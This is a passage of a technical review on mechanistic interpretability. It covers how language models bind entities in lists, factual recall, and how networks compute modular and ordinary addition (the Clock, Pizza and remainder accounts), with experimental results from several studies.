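On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which of them the model used. For example, consider this prompt with four pairs:

"Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

The fourth group, the group containing "Tim" and a pointer to "tea" all lead to "tea". To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second prompt with the same words in different pairs:

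"Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

Here the mechanisms also give the same answer, "pie". An interchange intervention copies the internal state at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first. The copied state can carry "group 2", "Ann" and a pointer to "pie", which correspond to one group in the second prompt but to three different groups in the first.

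| Mechanism that determines the output | What the copied state supplies | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Group 2 | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the copy has no effect) | – | tea |

For each model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the state at the last layer before the model looks up the answer. After the lookup, the state contains the word "pie" itself, so the effect of copying it would look like the reflexive mechanism. In Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, the last token gathers the binding information in layers 16 to 18.

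They checked this choice by changing the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, which the first prompt doesn't mention. After the copy, the model did not answer "cod", so the copied state must have held a pointer with nothing to point to in the first prompt. When they made the copy one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it wasn't simply avoiding things that are missing from the prompt.

The intervention replaces everything at the last token, so it shows what information the model uses but not which components supply it. Other experiments suggest that the information takes different paths. Gemma-2-2b-it normally answered 98% of questions correctly in a task about objects in boxes. When the answer came first in its group, blocking the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last,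 accuracy was 90% even with the word in the question blocked from attending to any of the listed objects or boxes in every layer. This fits the proposed mechanisms, because the model has to fetch a pointer from the earlier text but can take the word for a lexical search from the question.

### Position at the ends of a list, words in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two of ten tasks, one about boxes and one about musicians, and two of the smaller models on all ten. The other eight tasks included filling glasses with drinks and looking up entries in a Python dictionary. The tasks used lists of up to 20 groups of two or three words.

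In lists of 20, the positional mechanism determined nearly all answers when the copied position was at the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20% when it was in the middle. Many answers in the middle matched none of the three mechanisms but clustered around the copied position. The model still has information about position there, but it is imprecise, so a state carrying "group 10" might lead to the answer in group 9 or 11.

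The order of words within the group determines which mechanism compensates. If the answer comes first, the model mostly uses the reflexive mechanism, because the lexical one is hard to use when tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. If the answer comes last, the model mostly uses the lexical mechanism. If the answer is the middle word of three, the model uses both.

The mechanisms also affect each other. When the lexical and positional mechanisms indicate groups near each other, the lexical signal gets stronger and the positional one weaker. When the lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate groups near each other, the lexical signal gets weaker. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the prompts so that the lexical and reflexive signals referred to words missing from the first prompt, the model relied on the imprecise positional mechanism. This resembles self-repair, except that the positional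 mechanism was already active.

The extra text in longer lists doesn't seem to explain why position becomes less reliable. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded short lists with filler sentences to the length of a 20-group list, the results stayed close to those for short lists without padding. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism had less influence, and the positional information had nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

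The network therefore combines the three mechanisms in different proportions for different inputs, even within one task. This is one reason a circuit found on one part of a list may fail on another part.

### The combined model

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a causal model that predicts how likely the network is to choose the answer from each group after the intervention. Group i gets this score:

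score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] × [i = i_L] + w_ref[i_R] × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The square brackets after the last two multiplication signs equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of a single group. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of nearby groups. The width of the curve changes with the position in a list of n groups:

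σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The lexical and reflexive weights can differ between groups. A list of 20 groups therefore requires 44 fitted numbers: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and the three numbers that set the width.

To fit the weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, which can each take 20 values. They converted the network's scores into probabilities and averaged these over the 150 runs for each combination. They then chose the weights that best reproduced the averages on 70% of the combinations and used the rest for validation and testing.

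The headline figure of 95% agreement is a similarity between probability distributions, not the share of answers that the model predicts correctly. It equals 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The table gives this similarity for Gemma-2-2b-it on the music task, by the answer's position in its group.

| Version of the causal model | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
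|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, with the bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The earlier view was that the model retrieves the answer from exactly the group its positional information indicates. On average, this did slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. Allowing for blur in the positional information makes it much more useful, but the causal model still needs the other mechanisms. Dropping the lexical mechanism makes almost no difference when the answer comes first, and dropping the reflexive one makes little difference when the answer comes last. A researcher who tested just one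 word order could easily have concluded that there were only two mechanisms.

Equal probabilities score 0.50 on average, so 0.95 is about 90% of the way from that baseline to a perfect match. This is still a very good fit for such a simple formula.

### What the weights measure

The size of a weight doesn't directly show how much a mechanism influences the answer. Suppose that in the example with four pairs, the positional weight is 6 with a width of 1, the lexical weight is 2 and the reflexive weight is 1. The positional mechanism favours "jam", but the bell curve spreads its weight over neighbouring groups, so "jam" scores only 2.4. "Ale" gets 1.5 from the positional mechanism, because it is next to "jam", and 2 from the lexical mechanism, for a total of 3.5. Converted to probabilities, the scores make the lexical answer, "ale", the most likely at 57%, followed by "pie" at 21%, "jam" at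 20% and "tea" at 2%.

For the same reason, the fitted positional weights of two networks are hard to compare unless their curves have the same width. The overall scale of the weights also affects the comparison, because a network that makes more confident predictions would have larger weights for every mechanism.

The weights also come from inputs where the mechanisms disagree, so they measure which mechanism prevails in a conflict that ordinary prompts don't contain. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with the stronger of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer those two mechanisms shared. It might have given the same answer with either of them alone.

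Averaging over 150 runs also hides whether the mechanisms mix within each answer or vary across inputs, as averaging does with importance scores. An average of 50% for "ale" and 50% for "jam" could come from a model that gives each word 50% on every prompt, or from one that gives "ale" nearly 100% on half the prompts and "jam" nearly 100% on the rest. The formula therefore summarises average behaviour well but doesn't show which mechanism produced any particular answer, which matters for methods that assign each input to one algorithm.

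A fairer way to compare two networks is to measure how much worse the fit gets without each mechanism. When the answer came first in the music task, dropping the reflexive mechanism lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69 for Gemma-2-2b-it, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7b-it. Both models use all three mechanisms, but Qwen seems to depend much less on the reflexive one in this setting.

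### Comparing the mixture across 22 models

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, compared more models by counting how often the answer after the intervention matched each mechanism. They tested 22 models on 29 versions of the ten tasks, with 1,000 samples per version and 20 groups per list. Unlike the fitted weights, these shares are in the same units for every model. Four of the models show how much they vary:

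| Model | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Unknown | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24.1% | 23.1% | 17.4% | 27.4% | 8.0% |
| Command R7B | 21.8% | 23.8% | 17.5% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 12.7% | 15.1% | 25.4% | 6.5% | 40.3% |

Enouen and Galhotra connect the differences to how a model represents word order. Rotary position encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Thirteen of the models, including all nine that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, use it in the same way in every layer, while the other nine change or remove it in some layers. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three mechanisms in all thirteen models that use the encoding uniformly and in none of the other nine.

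This pattern is striking, but a model's most used mechanism is a crude summary of how it answers. Llama-3.1 8B and Command R7B use each of the three mechanisms at rates within 2.5 percentage points of each other, yet their most used mechanisms differ. Llama-3.1 8B has the same most used mechanism as Qwen2.5 72B, which uses it almost twice as often. The pattern also depends on counting the lexical and reflexive mechanisms separately. Together, they account for more answers than the positional mechanism in nine of the thirteen models that use rotary encoding throughout.

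The unknown answers, which made up between 6.5% and 43.2% of the total, are another difficulty. Some are probably positional answers that missed by a group or two, like those Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. If all of them were, the positional mechanism would also have the largest share in seven of the nine models that change or remove the encoding. This is an extreme assumption, but a smaller correction could change the label for a close case such as Command R7B. In Gemma-4 12B, the intervention often had no effect, so the three mechanisms describe only 53% of its answers.

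Some of the variation between models is real, however. Enouen and Galhotra also examined three 665-million-parameter models that other researchers had trained with the same settings except for their attention layers. In the box task, the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.30 in a standard model with rotary encoding in every layer, 0.40 in a model where half the layers could only attend to nearby tokens, and 0.14 in a model that also had no position encoding in the remaining layers. Later in training, the ratios were 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13, so the third model's ratio was about half the standard model's both times.

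The models also behaved differently in ways that fit these mixtures. In one test, they had to give the value attached to one of four keys, each made of four words. When the keys had two words in common, the standard model got 84.6% right and the model with the lowest ratio got 57.4%. When they had to return all the values for a key, which doesn't require choosing between similar keys, the model with the lowest ratio scored 80.8% and the standard model 35.0%.

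Even the standard model gave 57% lexical and only 18% positional answers in the box task, so rotary encoding doesn't guarantee that a model mainly uses position. The two types of model also separate on average across tasks, but not on every task. A mixture weight therefore describes a network on a particular set of inputs.

The list of three mechanisms may also be incomplete. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier accounts treat binding as one-dimensional, whereas ordinary text often spreads several facts about the same person across multiple sentences. It proposes that models use a grid with a cell for each combination of entity and relation. *Slot Machines* (2026) suggests that newer frontier models may bind entities in more sophisticated ways than the models it tested.

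### Factual recall as a sum

Researchers had already described a mixture of this kind in how models recall facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They found four kinds of contribution to the answer:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words associated with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy", even if the question is about something else.
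- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLP blocks at the last token also promote many countries.

"Italy" benefits from all four, so it can be the top answer even if most of them would not select it on their own. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding 1 point if it is divisible by 2 and 1 point if it is divisible by 3, then subtracting 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, because passing one test is not enough.

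Over 106 prompts, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered that logit. They also depend on the definition of a subject or relation head, which requires one source to contribute more than ten times as much as the other. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge this boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

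The importance of each contribution varied with the question. For questions about which sport someone plays, removing the subject heads' direct contribution to the output increased the model's prediction error by 17%, compared with 254% for relation heads. For questions about the main nutrient in a food, the increases were 191% for subject heads and 11% for relation heads.

The categories also didn't carry over neatly to a larger model. In Pythia-2.8B, relation heads promoted much the same sports whoever the question was about. In Pythia-6.9B, a head that attended only to the relation promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for everyone. Two models could therefore have the same share of relation heads even though those heads compute different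 things.

Self-repair shows that direct contributions alone don't reveal whether mechanisms work independently. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested independence more directly, using facts that change over time. For example, the answer to "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" depends on the year.

Niwa and colleagues found that the year affects the answer by two routes. The tokens of the person's name can attend to the year, and so can the last token of the prompt. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they blocked attention to the year from every later position except those being tested. They then measured how much each route increased the right answer's lead over an answer that was correct for another year. If the routes are independent, the increases from each route alone should add up to the increase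 with both open.

The sum of the increases from opening each route alone was within 5% of the joint increase in three models and 7% below it in the fourth. The two routes therefore behave much more like an ADDER gate than the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small do. They don't account for the whole increase in the unmodified models, since opening both produced only 69% to 90% of it.

The balance between the routes again depended on the question. For questions about which office a person held, the route through the name supplied 64% to 75% of the combined increase in all four models. For questions about sports teams, it supplied only 20% to 46%. Individual facts that relied more on this route in one model also tended to do so in the others, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 between pairs of models. One of the four is a further-trained version of another, but even the least similar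 pair had a clear correlation. A single average for each model would hide this similarity and mostly reflect the mix of questions in the dataset.

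## Addition: Clock, Pizza and partial methods that run together

Networks also combine several partial methods when they do arithmetic. Researchers have studied this most closely in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value p. When p is 12, as with hours on a clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with nearly the same design could learn two different algorithms, and that a network often runs several versions of an algorithm in parallel.

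### The Clock and Pizza algorithms

Both algorithms place the numbers from 0 to p − 1 on a circle. The point for a number a is

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

Here k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 1, consecutive numbers are next to each other on the circle. If k is 2, they are two places apart, and counting from 0 to p − 1 goes around the circle twice. A network usually has several circles, each with its own frequency.

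The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the angles of the two numbers. It does this by multiplying their coordinates:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

The network then compares the result with the point for each possible answer c, which gives the logit:

Clock logit = cos w(a+b) × cos wc + sin w(a+b) × sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

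The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Attention can perform the multiplication, since a head multiplies an attention weight by the content it copies, and both can depend on the input.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint is

[E(a) + E(b)]/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the center, and the regions closest to these lines look like pizza slices. The difference between the two numbers determines how far the midpoint is from the center.

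The midpoint's angle is only half of the one the network needs, and the point flips to the opposite side of the center when the first cosine is negative. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t (never more than 0.17 away). Applying this to the midpoint gives roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b), and a rotated version gives the matching sine. The last step is the same as in the Clock:

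Pizza logit = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)

An MLP block can easily compute absolute values. Its neurons typically apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The Pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply the two inputs together.

Real networks use many neurons for the doubling step. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, showed that each neuron in effect contributes a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles' total area is proportional to cos w(a+b−c). In the network they studied most closely, this approximation was off by 3% to 5%.

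### Which frequency carries the answer

The Pizza's logit formula differs from the Clock's only in the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which gives each frequency a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the difference between the two numbers. In the Clock, every frequency has a weight of 1 on every input.

For 40 + 11 with p = 59, the difference between the inputs is 29 and the answer is 51. At frequency 1, the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the center and the weight is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.03. At frequency 2, they are almost next to each other, and the weight is about 0.999. The logit of 51 exceeds that of 52 by only 0.00015 at frequency 1, compared with 0.023 at frequency 2, so nearly all of the evidence for this input comes from frequency 2. If the difference were 15, the weights would be 0.70 at frequency 1 and 0.03 at frequency 2.

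Averaged over all pairs of numbers, both frequencies have exactly the same weight, about 0.64, so averaged importance scores would hide this difference.

Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The formula gives these weights for four differences:

| Difference a − b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
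| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Each circle fails on a different set of inputs, so together the circles handle most inputs. The network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% with three. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

### How to tell the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that both solved modular addition with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other gave every token the same attention weight, so its attention layer could only add up what the tokens contained. They used two measures to distinguish the algorithms.

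Gradient symmetricity tests whether a small change to the embedding of a affects a logit in the same way as a small change to the embedding of b. The effects are the same in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two embeddings. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number's coordinates depends on the other's coordinates. The score was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the one with ordinary attention.

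Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the average spread of that logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. An ideal Pizza would score 0, because pairs with the same difference would all have the same logit. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85.

Under the Clock formula, every correct answer should have the same logit, but when Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Clock network, the correct answer's logit varied with the sum. They had not expected this, and suspect that the network's final step is imprecise.

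A formula's fit to the logits is weaker evidence, because the two formulas give similar logits. For single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated ideal logits from each formula and found that each explained 81% of the variance in the other. The average of |cos x| is 2/π and the average of its square is 1/2, so the shared variance should be (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π², or about 0.81, which matches their result. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula could therefore find a good fit in a network that implements Pizza exactly.

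To find out what makes a network learn one algorithm or the other, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with attention ranging from constant to ordinary. Those with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. Wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues say this is because extra width makes the linear layers more powerful but does little for attention, which still assigns a single number to each pair of tokens.

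Because the change was continuous, they think some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Their experiments make such hybrids plausible, but they did not analyze one in detail to confirm it.

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fit neither the Clock nor the Pizza description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves. The researchers left the algorithms of these networks for later work.

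### Redundancy across frequencies

Running an algorithm at several frequencies makes a network more robust, but in a different way from the backup heads in GPT-2 small. All the frequencies are active in the undamaged network, and when some are removed, the remaining ones determine the answer.

Sager and colleagues measured this in networks with p = 31, which allows 15 possible frequencies. They compared ordinary training with a version that gave every neuron in the first hidden layer a learning signal of the same size. This version spread the computation over more neurons, raising the effective number, as measured from the neurons' outgoing weights, from 154 to 254 out of 256. The table shows the share of test sums that the networks still got right when only the strongest frequencies were kept, or when those frequencies were removed.

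| Change to the network | Training | 2 frequencies | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest | Ordinary | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% |
| Keep only the strongest | Equalized | 14% | 42% | 69% | 86% |
| Remove the strongest | Ordinary | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% |
| Remove the strongest | Equalized | 91% | 73% | 46% | 23% |

In the ordinary networks, the two strongest frequencies alone could solve only 23% of sums, yet the networks still got 83% right without them. These frequencies are therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, and a circuit containing only them would describe the networks poorly.

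Sager and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training produce the same algorithm. In both cases, the trigonometric formula alone gave the right answer to every test sum, and the networks showed no sign of the Pizza's dependence on a − b. But the networks responded differently to damage. When each lost its four strongest frequencies, the ordinary network got 44% right and the equalized one 73%.

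The formula also accounted for only 57% of the variance in the logits in the ordinary network and 42% in the equalized one. The unexplained parts had a correlation of only 0.235 between ordinary networks with different starting weights, so they are probably not a second algorithm that all these networks learn. Still, the Fourier account doesn't predict much of the networks' scores for wrong answers.

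*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the frequencies combine in a two-layer network. Each neuron settles on one frequency and promotes the right answer, but also adds noise that depends on the neuron's position in the cycle. When neurons cover all the frequencies and are spread evenly around each cycle, most of the noise cancels, as in a majority vote.

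Two false peaks remain, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 with p = 23, the logits are proportional to 10.5 for the right answer (8), 4.75 for each of the false peaks (6 and 10), and −1 for everything else. He and colleagues trace the false peaks to the factor that depends on a − b; their version squares this factor. They proved the result for neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU, but a network trained with ReLU remained fully accurate when they replaced ReLU with squaring.

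A network can also handle the inputs on which the Pizza method is weak by using a second signal at twice the frequency. Two numbers that are almost opposite each other on one circle are almost in the same place on a circle with twice the frequency. Zhong and colleagues found such "accompanying pizzas" in their network's embeddings, although these contributed little to its answers.

The doubled frequency mattered more in Yip and colleagues' networks, which also had constant attention. In their main network, the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula explained 98%. The Clock formula fit better because many neurons also responded, more weakly, at double their main frequency. This added a term proportional to −cos w(a−b) × cos w(a+b−c), which is positive for exactly the inputs on which the Pizza is weak.

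Suppose this term is half as strong as the main one. The combined weight is then |cos(w(a−b)/2)| − 0.5 × cos w(a−b), which stays between 0.5 and 0.75. For 40 + 11 at frequency 1, this term raises the weight from 0.03 to 0.53. The network then behaves much like a Clock, which has a constant weight, although the network never multiplies the two inputs together.

When Yip and colleagues looked only at the part of the MLP's output that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 85%. The network's label therefore depends on whether one describes its main component or its overall output. Across 151 networks, about 84% of neurons had a second strongest frequency that was double their main one, so the main network was not unusual.

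### An approximate remainder procedure

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only one of the 91 (7 × 13) whole numbers from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

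Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus form a coset. A network could compute which coset the answer belongs to for each factor, then find the number that is in all of these cosets. This doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 59, which has no factors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are close together on a circle with a given frequency.

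For 40 + 11 = 51, the approximate cosets of five numbers centered on the answer are as follows:

| Frequency | Numbers closest to 51 on the circle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49, 50, 51, 52, 53 |
| 2 | 21, 22, 50, 51, 52 |
| 7 | 9, 17, 26, 34, 51 |

Only 51 is in all three groups. In a network, the groups are larger and their edges are gradual. Each neuron gives more support to numbers nearer the middle of its group, and the right answer gets the highest total support across all neurons.

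The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which McCracken and colleagues call n. They proved that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Here ρ is the desired probability of success, and δ is the required margin between the right answer's logit and any wrong answer's, as a fraction of the maximum logit. With n = 59, five frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every wrong answer's by more than a tenth of the maximum.

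The experiments covered MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and both prime and composite moduli. As the theory predicts, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in MLPs and in networks with constant or learned attention. First-layer neurons nearly always followed simple waves in a and b. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors, the networks favored frequencies that produce exact cosets. This preference is good evidence for the remainder account, because neither the Clock nor the Pizza formula alone predicts it.

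The unification does remove some superficial differences. Yip and colleagues' main network used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, none of which appears among the main circles of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, so a circuit comparison based on frequencies would find no overlap. But renumbering the inputs turns a wave of any of these frequencies into a wave of frequency 1, so the two networks could still use the same procedure.

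### Whether the Clock and Pizza still differ

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that can be implemented with different data structures. They accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could compute the same features. On this view, the remainder procedure is a coarser description, and the circuits it describes can still differ.

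An interchange intervention would again distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. The sums 40 + 11 and 26 + 25 both equal 51, but the numbers differ by 29 in the first and by 1 in the second. In a Clock, the internal state after adding the angles is the same for both sums, so swapping it changes nothing. In a Pizza with frequency 1, swapping the midpoints changes the weight from 0.03 to 0.999. The remainder procedure has no variable for this weight, so it can't predict which inputs will be difficult for the network or how the swap will change the logits. The proof about the number of frequencies also leaves out the weight, because it adds up plain cosines, as in the Clock.

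In a later paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the networks labeled Clock and Pizza compute the sum in the same way. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock network and examined the inputs to a group of its neurons that share a frequency. These inputs filled a disc, as the midpoints do in the Pizza. A Clock should place them on a circle, because every pair with the same sum should end up at the same point.

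They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded the pair of numbers that activated each neuron most. In networks with constant or learned attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close on the circle, which is another sign of the Pizza. The distributions for these two designs were very similar. The distribution was quite different for an MLP that received the two numbers separately, because its neurons could respond to each number at a different point in the cycle.

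If this is right, the pure Clock may be rare in trained networks. But the networks still differed on the original measures. The distance between their distributions (0 means identical) was 0.03 for the neurons' preferred inputs, but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that neither measure always separates the designs. They also found that a few neurons in networks with learned attention contain a product-like term of the kind the Clock requires.

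Most plausibly, both designs rely mainly on midpoints, and learned attention adds some multiplication, which makes the output less dependent on a − b. If so, the Clock and the Pizza are two ends of a range, and labeling every network as one or the other would be misleading.

Later researchers still use the distinction between Clock and Pizza. In November 2026, Sager and colleagues tested their networks for the Pizza and ruled it out because distance irrelevance was at least 0.97. But their networks received the two numbers separately, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that this design generally gives high scores. A network with a high score has output that resembles a Clock's, but it may not produce that output by adding angles on each circle.

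### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models learn addition alongside everything else, and their sums don't normally wrap around. Several teams have tried to identify the algorithm these models use and have given it different names.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The circuit they found had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the later layers, about 200 MLP neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high.

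Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active in subtraction when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number has a certain remainder or when both numbers are odd. For "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Different prompts activate different combinations of neurons.

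Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons by comparing the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that should activate a given heuristic. They assigned the heuristic to the neuron if the overlap was above 60%. This procedure labeled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They also ablated the neurons for one heuristic at a time and measured accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic and on prompts that did not. They concluded that the unordered combination of heuristics explains most of the models' accuracy.

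The remaining 9% of neurons have no label, and a 60% threshold means that labelled neurons can also do something else. Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the models answered correctly, which is reasonable for finding the circuit, but the 0.96 therefore doesn't cover the models' mistakes. A list of what each neuron responds to also doesn't explain how earlier layers produce the inputs that make it respond.

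Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers as a helix, which combines circles with a straight direction that tracks size. They propose that a model uses a version of the Clock to turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. In the model they describe in most detail, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and MLP blocks 19 to 27 and a few attention heads use it to produce the logits.

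Their best evidence is that a helix for the answer with only nine parameters matched the model's internal state at some layers better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions. They take this helix as compelling evidence for the Clock in all three models they studied. That conclusion is premature, because the Pizza also produces a point at the angle for a + b. Finding the helix shows what the model computed, but not whether it multiplied coordinates to do so. A collection of heuristic neurons could produce the same helix.

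Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the approximate size of the sum, and the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. If the estimate is within about five of the true answer, only 95 fits both. Lindsey and colleagues traced these paths by replacing parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret. The substitute reproduces the original imperfectly, so the explanation leaves out part of the computation.

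Other studies describe different ways of dividing the task. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found that MLP blocks use slow waves to approximate the size of an answer, while attention layers use fast waves to work out remainders. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) instead describes separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that treat a three-digit number as one token.

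### Whether these accounts conflict

The accounts partly describe the same thing at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues describe individual neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the overall shape of the internal state. The response of a neuron that detects sums ending in 5 repeats every ten numbers, so the neuron can be part of a circle with a period of 10. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 carries information about size. The two paths described by Lindsey and colleagues combine the same kinds of information.

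The toy networks make this connection easier to see. "Ends in 5" defines an exact coset, and an estimate of the size then picks out one member of it. So the finding that individual neurons follow heuristics does not rule out an algorithm that many neurons carry out together, even if the heuristics look unrelated.

Differences between the models studied are also unlikely to explain all the disagreement. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts the evidence for algorithms with the evidence for heuristics, and gives a layer-by-layer account of addition in LLaMA-3-8B, the main model Nikankin and colleagues studied. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and finds 28 neurons in one MLP block that use waves to compute the sum of two numbers.

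According to that paper, the model uses the same base-10 addition for months, weekdays and hours. For example, to find the month six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats this reuse as a reason to expect the model to handle new kinds of addition correctly.

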